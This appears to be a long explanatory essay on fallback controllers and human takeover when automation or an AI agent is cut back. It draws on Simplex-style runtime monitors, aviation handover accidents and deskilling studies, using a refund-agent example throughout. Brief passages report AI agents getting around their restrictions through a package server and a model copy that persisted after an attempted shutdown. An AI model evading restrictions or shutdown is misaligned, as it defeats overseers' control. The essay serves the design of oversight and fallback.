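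Lui Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list first. A verified program checks that the result is in order and prevents the fast program from adding or deleting items. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead.

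A sorted list is unusually easy to check. A plant's monitor often can't determine whether a command is the right one, but it can check whether the plant could still recover afterwards. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and allow the rest without confirming that they are right. On the Boeing 777, one of his examples, the newer flight software should stay within limits that the older, simpler software can handle.

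*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It defines the recoverable region *R* as a set of admissible states that the system never leaves if the simple controller takes over anywhere inside it. Some admissible states are outside *R*. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time.

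To decide when to switch, engineers shrink *R* by the furthest the system could move before the simple controller takes effect. Take a tank whose level must not exceed 100 cm. The level can rise by 2 cm a second, and switching to the simple controller, which closes the inlet, takes 5 seconds. The monitor must act when

level ≥ 100 − (2 × 5) = 90 cm

If the monitor waited until 95 cm, the tank could reach 105 cm before the inlet closed. A real monitor needs a larger margin. If it reads the level once a second, the water could rise another 2 cm between readings, so it must act at 88 cm. If the gauge can also be wrong by 1 cm, the monitor must act at 87 cm. These margins reduce the range of levels in which the complex controller can work, but faster switching restores some of that range. If switching took 1 second, the limit would rise from 87 cm to 95 cm.

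The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the system is safe and stable. As with the shop's circuit breaker, the threshold for returning should be stricter than the one for falling back, so the tank's monitor might switch back only once the level is down to 75 cm.

The proof of safety covers only the faults the engineers considered. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the simple controller and the monitor must both run correctly in every control cycle. If both share a computer with the complex controller, an operating system crash leaves the plant unprotected. Sha suggests putting the simple controller on its own chip, and also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part. A jammed inlet valve would also defeat the tank's monitor, because the simple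 controller could no longer stop the water.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought on how much engineers must verify. One requires them to verify the backup and the monitor rigorously, while the other does not assume the backup is safe. The second approach suits systems with no provably safe backup, but the monitor must then check the backup's commands as well.

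### Controllers that learn

Engineers now use the Simplex design for controllers built from neural networks, which are too complicated to verify in the usual way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can propose any action, but it may act only while the safety conditions hold. The backup doesn't have to do the same job. A delivery robot's backup might only be able to brake, for instance, which is enough if stopping is safe.

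The hard part is working out the region from which the backup controller can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), which deals with mobile robots, concludes that the switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe this region. If they describe it too cautiously, the robot keeps switching to its slow controller unnecessarily. Some of the methods the paper reviews therefore check commands while the robot is moving, and one group of them uses a stored safe plan if the check takes too long.

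A backup controller does not help if the system misreads its surroundings. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the approach to perception and lets the learned and safe parts exchange information. It also notes that running copies of the same learned system offers limited protection because the copies may share design faults. The shop would have this problem if it used a second copy of the refund agent's model to check the first.

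Most of this work concerns physical dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead checks whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A turn can be safe and still leave the vehicle unable to finish its journey. This kind of check is closer to what an AI agent needs, since a refund can be harmless in itself but use up money the shop has promised to someone else.

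### AI control of cooling and chemical plants

Google's data centres are an early example of AI control with an ordinary fallback. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators then applied by hand. The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which changed the settings itself.

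Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the best one that met its safety limits. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The chosen action then went to the data centre's control system, which checked it against a separate set of limits before carrying it out. Cooling energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, even though the engineers had restricted the AI to a narrow operating range.

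Operators could leave AI mode at any time and return to the rules and heuristics that had run the cooling before. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. The designers also included constant communication between the AI and the site, similar to a heartbeat, and designed transfers to be smooth so that the equipment didn't jolt, as in bumpless transfer. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the data centres used the fallback or whether a transfer ever went badly, so the evidence that it worked comes mostly from its design.

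In 2022, Yokogawa and the Japanese chemical company JSR announced that an AI controller had run part of a distillation process for 35 days by adjusting the valves directly. Operators had previously done this by hand because PID loops and other established methods couldn't manage it, so the fallback was presumably manual control.

### From tanks to AI agents

Sha and colleagues assume that engineers can observe the state of the plant and control it. For the refund agent, the quantity that corresponds to the tank's level is the total of wrong refunds so far. Suppose the shop can afford to lose $2,000, the agent can lose at most $400 a minute, and switching to approval mode takes three minutes. By the tank formula, the shop must act by

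2,000 − (400 × 3) = $800

But the shop has no gauge for wrong refunds. It has to check a sample, which takes 40 minutes, and the agent could lose $16,000 in that time. With a delay that long, no switching point is safe, because the shop could exceed its limit before the check is finished.

A permanent spending cap solves this if it applies minute by minute. At $40 a minute (the earlier cap of $2,400 an hour), the agent can lose at most $1,720 during the 43 minutes of the check and the switch, which is within the $2,000. The width of the pipe limits how fast water can rise in a tank, but software has no such natural limit, so operators have to create one. However, a permanent cap would keep most honest customers waiting even on ordinary days.

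Other harms happen in a single step. An agent that emails a customer's records to a stranger causes permanent harm immediately. For systems like this, Sha and colleagues measure the safety margin as the number of hazardous states the system must pass through before an accident. Their example is a child-proof medicine cap, which adds one state because someone must push it down before turning it. Holding every email from the refund agent for ten minutes would similarly add a state, but it would help only if something checks the email during the wait.

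The shop also lacks a verified simple controller that can do the agent's job, because no short program can judge whether a photograph shows a broken vase. A program that holds every payment is easy to verify and protects the money, but it would leave 600 more customers waiting every hour. A better backup might automatically pay claims below $20 when the courier confirms that it lost the parcel, and hold the rest. The shop could verify those rules and keep them ready.

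Simplex can work even when the complex part behaves badly or is a person. Sha gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. Nobody can verify that a patient in pain will use the button correctly, so the pump has to be safe however the patient uses it. This works because the button is the patient's only way to get more morphine, whereas OpenAI's agents found a way around their restrictions through the package server. The pump also has only one quantity to limit. An agent with a browser, an email account and the ability to run code can do harm in ways that a monitor's designers didn't think to measure, and the monitor can't calculate a margin for those dangers.

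## What happened when aircraft handed control back to pilots?

Modern airliners reduce their own automation and hand control back to the pilot when their computers lose data they need. The pilot may only have been watching the instruments a second earlier. Flight recorders capture these handovers second by second, so investigators can often work out why one succeeded and another failed.

### Control laws

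The pilots of an Airbus A330 don't move the surfaces on its wings and tail directly. Each has a sidestick, a small joystick that sends signals to the flight control computers, and the computers calculate how far to move each surface. Engineers call the rules for this calculation control laws. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigation of an A330 crash, describes the following laws:

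| Law | What the sidestick does | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Forward and back: commands how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes down. Sideways: commands how fast it rolls | Limits on pitch, bank, structural load, speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | The same | Fewer, and the aircraft can stall |
| Alternate 2 | Forward and back: as in normal law. Sideways: moves the roll surfaces directly | Fewer, sometimes only the limit on structural load |
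| Direct | Moves all the surfaces directly | None |

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. In normal law, an A330 won't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In the other laws it can stall, although a warning should sound first.

Disagreement between sensors can trigger a step down. An A330 has three airspeed measurements, and the flight control computers normally use the middle one. If one differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate 2 law. They also switch if the airspeed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second. The aircraft goes into direct law after more serious losses, such as the failure of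 all three primary flight control computers.

The autopilot is a separate layer that works through the same computers, so pilots can turn it off and remain in normal law. They can separately turn off autothrust, which controls engine power, and the flight directors, which display bars showing where to steer.

A pilot who turns off the autopilot before landing chooses the moment and knows the reason. When the aircraft disconnects it, the cause is usually missing or contradictory data, so the pilots lack reliable data too. The computers also can't check whether anyone is ready to take over. An automatic circuit breaker at the refund shop could cause the same problem by sending staff 600 claims an hour with no explanation of what had gone wrong.

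### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night at 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain resting. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate 2, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Autothrust disconnected a few seconds later. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

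The pilot needed to do very little. BEA simulated the first minute and found that without his inputs the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed. The airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds and was correct again before the stall.

Alternate 2 changed how the aircraft responded when the pilot moved the sidestick left or right, but not when he moved it forward or back. He moved it almost from stop to stop while trying to level the wings. BEA suggests that he may have pulled back so hard partly because he had difficulty combining the two kinds of response. Its other explanations include surprise and an altitude reading that was about 300 feet too low, also because of the ice.

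The crew could see which functions they had lost but not why. One of the computers' checks was designed to detect blocked airspeed tubes, and it worked. But the cockpit screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law, with no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings.

A pilot must press a button to restore the autopilot, but the flight director bars reappear automatically when enough of the readings agree. On flight 447, they disappeared and reappeared several times. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, they returned in a mode that directed the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. Nobody called out the change of mode, and BEA thinks the bars probably influenced the pilot.

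The stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It stopped while the stall was getting worse, because the software treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced the warning.

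### Handovers that didn't end in a crash

Accident reports overrepresent failed takeovers because investigators seldom write reports about flights that land normally. BEA partly corrected for this by studying 13 other flights on which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on its own on all 13 flights, and on 12 the controls stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. Every crew kept control, and apart from deliberate descents, the aircraft's altitude varied by about 1,000 feet.

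The crews on the earlier flights generally held the aircraft steady or descended until the readings recovered. BEA found no sign that any of them had carried out the official procedure, which was to turn off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors and then set a known pitch and engine power. Four crews did not identify the problem correctly. The airline, Airbus and the regulators had counted on the procedure to control the risk, but because those flights ended safely, they had not examined why crews weren't using it.

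Turning the autopilot back on was also risky. Seven crews did this during the failure, and in two of these cases the airspeed readings agreed with each other but were wrong. Agreement between sensors is weak evidence of recovery if ice can affect them all.

Of these 14 handovers, only flight 447's ended in a crash. The true failure rate is probably lower than 7%, since a crash is much harder to miss than a safe landing. BEA lacked enough data to study several other known cases, and crews often reported incidents too vaguely for anyone to investigate them properly.

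Accident reports are better evidence of how pilots fail when taking over than of how often they fail. The reports can also suggest whether another crew would have made the same mistake. BEA concluded that other pilots might well have ignored the first, brief stall warning on flight 447, because crews on earlier flights had tended to dismiss such warnings as false.

### Qantas 72

On Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth in October 2008, the captain was already flying by hand when the most dangerous failure occurred. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes how one of the A330's three air data units began sending false readings. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The crew engaged the second autopilot, but the captain turned it off after 15 seconds because the procedure for unreliable airspeed required it.

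Less than two minutes later, the aircraft suddenly pitched down to 8.4 degrees. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The pitch-down threw people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.

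Turning off the autopilot could not have kept the nose from dropping, because the flight control computers still controlled the aircraft's pitch. If one angle-of-attack reading jumped, their software used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This usually filtered out false readings, but it failed when two false spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The computers then lowered the nose in response to a false reading.

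The crew's on-screen checklist didn't solve the problem either. They followed its instruction to change the source of the captain's attitude and heading information, but the faulty unit kept running. The ATSB found that the unit's false readings would continue until someone shut it down. Airbus later gave crews a procedure for this failure and redesigned the software.

After the second pitch-down, the captain reduced the automation further. He turned off autothrust in case the false data affected the engines, and flew by hand using the standby instruments. About 45 minutes later, he landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia.

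The crew believed the aircraft was in direct law because its automatic trim had stopped working. Trim is an adjustment that saves the pilot from holding constant pressure on the controls. According to *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, a summary of the investigation, the aircraft was only in alternate law and had lost its automatic trim for another reason. The mistake seems to have done no harm, because the captain had to trim by hand either way.

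Alternate law may even have helped on Qantas 72, because it removes the protection against a high angle of attack. That protection could have kept flight 447 from stalling, but on Qantas 72 it was acting on false readings, so losing it probably made another pitch-down less likely.

### Three Boeing 737 MAX flights

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could lower the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots could stop it with two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. After that, they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel in the cockpit by hand.

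| Flight | What the crew did with the switches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 43, October 28, 2018 | Cut off the electric trim and used the wheel | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | Did not use the cutout switches | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | Cut off the electric trim but could not turn the wheel | Crashed, killing 157 people |

The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. The crew of flight 43 needed time to work out what was happening. According to the official findings, as reproduced by AirInsight, they "eventually observed and recognized" the stabiliser moving by itself. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, could watch without having to fly.

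The next crew, on flight 610, didn't benefit from what the flight 43 crew had learned. The Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), found that the record of defects after flight 43 was incomplete and that the fault remained. Boeing also had not told pilots about MCAS. The captain repeatedly raised the nose using the electric trim switches on the control column. Each correction worked briefly, but MCAS stayed on and pushed the nose down again.

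Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and follow an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. That procedure uses a cutout switch, which offers little protection if people don't know when to use it. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, investigators found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong.

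By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing and the US regulator had issued instructions about the switches. The crew used them after MCAS had activated twice. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains that this stopped MCAS but left the pilots with only a hand-operated wheel to move the stabiliser. The cockpit recording, described in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, indicates that both pilots strained to turn the wheel and said it wasn't working. The stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, and at high speed the force of the air on the tail made the wheel very hard to turn.

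Ethiopia's preliminary report indicates that the crew briefly used the electric trim again about two and a half minutes later, which suggests they had turned the switches back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down for the last time.

The crew of flight 302 cut off the electric trim after they had recognised the fault but before they had corrected its effects. The US regulator had noted in its instructions that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the forces on the controls before cutting it off. AIN (2022) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought the Ethiopian investigators should have examined why the crew did not trim the nose up enough. The NTSB also criticised their draft for leaving out whether the crew understood how airspeed affected the force needed to move the wheel.

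The Ethiopian investigators focused on MCAS and Boeing's failure to provide adequate procedures. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a part but also blamed the crew's handling of the emergency and the airline's preparation, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. Both explanations can be true. Trimming first would probably have helped, but the pilots had only minutes to work this out while countering a system that should not have depended on one sensor.

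The pilots needed to stop MCAS and keep their own electric trim, but the cutout switches disconnected both. If the refund shop used a single login for everything, disabling it would likewise cut off access the shop still needed.

Delay can make it harder for people to take over at the shop too. If the agent approves 120 bad claims an hour for three hours before anyone restricts it, staff will have 360 wrong refunds to trace while 600 new claims arrive every hour. A team that can handle the normal queue might not be able to do both.

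### Mode confusion and dropping down a level

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots and cockpit automation in the 1990s, helped explain mode confusion. In this error, a person believes that an automated system is in one mode when it is in another, and so misunderstands its behaviour or gives it the wrong command. It is especially likely when the mode changes without the person commanding it. For example, the crew of flight 447 did not notice that the flight director had changed mode, and the Qantas crew wrongly believed that they were in direct law.

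Airlines have long taught pilots to drop to a lower level of automation when confused. Warren Vanderburgh, a training captain at American Airlines, popularised the advice in a 1997 lecture, *Children of the Magenta*. The advice was that pilots confused by the programmed flight computer should give the autopilot simple commands, such as a heading and an altitude, and fly by hand if that doesn't help. Airbus guidance quoted by BEA similarly required pilots to disconnect any automatic system that behaved unexpectedly if they couldn't immediately tell why.

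The advice helps because simpler modes are easier to understand and pilots can act before they have found the fault, as the Qantas captain did when he turned off autothrust. But it assumes that pilots realise they are confused, that the lower level of automation excludes the fault, and that they can fly well at that level. Turning off the autopilot on Qantas 72 left the faulty data in the flight controls, and the pilots of flight 447 lost control at the lower level.

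*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) examined these problems for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The working group included Sarter and Woods as well as pilots, airlines and manufacturers. It analysed accidents, incident reports and observations of normal flights, and produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations. It credited automation with contributing significantly to aviation's safety record. It also found that pilots regularly prevent problems from becoming accidents, which accident statistics don't show.

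The group also found that pilots still made mistakes in selecting and understanding modes, and that some relied too heavily on automation or were reluctant to intervene. It found weaknesses in manual flying too, which later experiments on skill loss and takeovers have explored. *Safety and Automation in Aviation*, a presentation on lessons from this work, adds that the problem is sometimes a system's complexity rather than its automation. Removing one automatic function can make a complicated cockpit harder to understand if the others keep working in unfamiliar combinations.

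Some airlines told the working group that they had stopped teaching automation as a strict sequence of levels. Pilots can turn the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors on and off separately, so many combinations can't be ranked as higher or lower. For example, flying by hand with the flight directors on gives the pilot manual control but still displays guidance from a system that may be faulty. These airlines instead let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

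A later FAA presentation recommends focusing policy on managing the flight path. Pilots would first determine where the aircraft should be going and whether it is going there, then use whatever automation helps. The equivalent for the refund agent is to first identify which payments must stop and which customers still need an answer. A general instruction to drop one autonomy level might leave the payments running or stop the answers unnecessarily.

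### The A320 software reversion

Sometimes the automation is the best protection available. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark descended for several seconds without a command. According to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025), the autopilot corrected the descent, and early evidence pointed to a fault in one of the computers that move the control surfaces. Turning off the autopilot would have removed the system that was correcting the descent and left the suspect computer running.

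Airbus (2025) announced on November 28 that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the A320's flight controls need. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, attributes the weakness to a software update. Its emergency directive required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the aircraft's next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base.

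For most aircraft, this meant rolling back from software version L104 to the earlier L103+. ch-aviation (2025) reported that the directive covered about 6,000 aircraft and that some older ones needed new hardware. The work took about three hours per aircraft, according to AeroMorning. Within days, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed it, CAPA reported.

The rollback avoided the difficulties of a handover in flight because technicians made the change on the ground and pilots did not have to take over any of the computer's work. Airlines could also identify which aircraft had the affected version, whereas OpenAI found another copy of its research model six days after it thought it had shut the model down. The A320s had a suitable earlier version to return to, so they lost the improvements in L104 but did not have to fly in a degraded mode.

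## Can people do the work when the AI is cut back?

The A320 rollback gave pilots no extra work, but most reductions in an AI agent's scope or autonomy leave someone with more to do. If the refund shop revokes its agent's permission to decide claims, its clerks have to decide 600 an hour. They can take over only if they understand what has gone wrong, they still know how to do the job, and there are enough of them to keep up.

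Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation tends to make the operators of industrial plants less able to take over. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators, including emergencies. Something is usually wrong when operators have to take over, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But their skills have faded from lack of use, and correcting their own clumsy adjustments adds to their workload. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that these problems remained.

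### Understanding what is happening

Bainbridge noticed that plant operators often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Watching the automation beforehand is of limited help, because after about half an hour even motivated people can't effectively monitor a display where little happens. At the refund shop, 300 new claims would arrive while the clerks spent half an hour catching up.

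Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, an early kind of AI program, gave volunteers different amounts of help. When the system failed, people who had relied on more automation took longer to make decisions and understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively following the system's solution. The effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation.

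Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did, then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while it worked (0.51) and worse performance after it failed (−0.34). The harm seemed greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included both kinds of automation, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, although only two of these experiments appear to have measured that performance.

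This result is a problem for approval mode, because the agent still chooses. If the agent laid out the evidence and let the clerk choose, the clerk would probably be better prepared to continue without the agent. But each claim would take longer, and the experiments may not predict what happens in a real workplace. Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have debated this research with other specialists, doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system.

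Driving provides much more data on how fast people react. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. On average, drivers braked, steered or pressed a button 2.72 seconds after a warning or hazard appeared. The average ranged from 0.69 seconds in one condition to 19.79 seconds in another, where drivers had a 60-second countdown. The table shows what affected reaction times within experiments.

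| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having closed eyes beforehand, instead of being alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Having more time before the danger | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Hearing or feeling the alert, instead of only seeing it | 1.41 seconds faster |
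| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes, type of alert and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers with more time may choose to use it, so a slow takeover is not always a bad one. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend more research on the difference between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they want to.

People can take over quickly and still do the work badly. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A later meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia found that people tended to drive worse after a takeover if they had been doing another task or had little warning. The pilot of Air France 447 reacted within seconds, before he understood what had happened. A clerk at the shop can click "reject" just as quickly, but needs several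 minutes to read the order, the delivery record and the earlier emails.

### Keeping the skill

People forget some skills much faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, although only two said they ever practised with all the automation off.

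The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. Without the computer that normally follows the route for them, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. In another test, the researchers made all the airspeed readings wrong and disabled the warning that would have identified the fault. Fifteen pilots diagnosed the problem, but 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half the group set it off at least four times.

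Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off the stall warning more often. The researchers suggest that pilots can preserve these skills by following the automation's work closely. This is plausible, but the study can't rule out that the less attentive pilots were already worse at navigating and avoiding stalls.

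Removing part of the automation sometimes caused more errors than removing more of it. During the abandoned landing, pilots who flew by hand but kept the automatic engine control and steering guidance missed 38% of their speed targets. When they flew without the guidance and set the engine power themselves, they missed 6%. The shop's clerks might have similar trouble working around a half-disabled agent, so the shop should test the reduced mode as well as fully manual work.

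*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible polyps during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

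The study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them could explain the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. For example, patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. These are the growths most likely to become cancer, so it isn't clear how much the drop would have harmed patients.

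In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but interpreted it differently. They suggested that doctors with AI may spend less effort spotting polyps and more on other parts of the examination, such as making sure they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They thought this shift would be unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed proper trials.

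One such trial has since found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

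| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the gain disappeared when they worked without it. An operator who measures people's performance with AI may therefore overestimate how well they would do alone, even if they have lost no skill. The trial is limited because most doctors used the AI for only about 100 to 300 examinations, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer after they stopped using it.

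The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one hospital for a longer period, three years, and found no decline in their performance in examinations without AI, based on more than 4,700 matched cases. The research team included developers of the AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence that clinicians lost skill only in the Polish study. Experienced doctors may well lose some ability to spot polyps, but the evidence doesn't support assuming a loss as large as six percentage points everywhere.

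People who learn a job with AI already in place may have a bigger problem, because they never acquire the skill. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators whose successors would not have the same experience. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested a modern version of this concern in a randomised trial published in January 2026. Fifty-two programmers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group finished only slightly faster and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which is also what a programmer would most need to do if the AI failed.

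People can do worse without AI after using it for only a few minutes, which is too short for an established skill to fade. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment with 168 people, half of whom had AI help until the last three problems. They solved 76% of those three, compared with 89% for people who had worked alone. They also skipped more problems, as people did in the paper's earlier mathematics experiments. This suggests that some of the difficulty after AI is suddenly cut back comes from lower motivation, which more training might not fix.

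### When AI disappears suddenly

Italy's data protection authority unintentionally created a larger experiment in 2023 when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy from the start of April until late that month. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the public activity of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their first analysis found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. But Italians also made more use of tools for getting around the block, so the recovery doesn't show that the programmers had learned to manage without ChatGPT.

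Their later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers found that less experienced programmers produced more and better work for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps the less experienced had been losing time on poor suggestions, and the experienced had been using ChatGPT for work they could easily check. Whatever the reason, a company can't assume that removing an AI tool will affect its most experienced people least.

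The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, when people consulted it as a chatbot and still did most of the work themselves. Losing an agent that does whole tasks would probably be more disruptive. In February 2026, METR reported that it had trouble repeating its trial of AI's effect on experienced programmers, partly because many of them no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

Shorter interruptions can also change what people do. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading in US shares fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with recent news. Some investors apparently waited or did less instead of doing the same analysis by hand. Waiting may be fine for an investor, but it would be harder for the shop because its customers would keep sending claims.

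### Having enough people

Suppose a clerk working alone can handle 12 claims an hour, at five minutes each. The shop would need 50 clerks to replace the agent completely. If it has ten, they can handle 120 claims an hour and will fall behind by 480 every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 3,840 customers will be waiting, and the same ten clerks would need another 32 hours to answer them even if no new claims arrived.

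If the agent still gathers the evidence and drafts a decision, a clerk might approve or reject a claim in one minute, and ten clerks could keep up. The table compares this with the two minutes per claim assumed earlier for approval mode, and with out-of-practice clerks who handle only nine claims an hour on their own.

| How the clerks work | Claims per clerk per hour | Clerks needed | Backlog after eight hours with ten clerks |
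|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, in practice | 12 | 50 | 3,840 |
| Alone, out of practice | 9 | 67 | 4,080 |
| Approving, two minutes each | 30 | 20 | 2,400 |
| Approving, one minute each | 60 | 10 | None |

Ten clerks keep up only if nothing interrupts them. If each takes a five-minute break every hour, the team can handle 550 claims an hour and the queue grows by 50. Even without breaks, they couldn't clear a backlog, such as the claims that arrived while they were working out what had happened.

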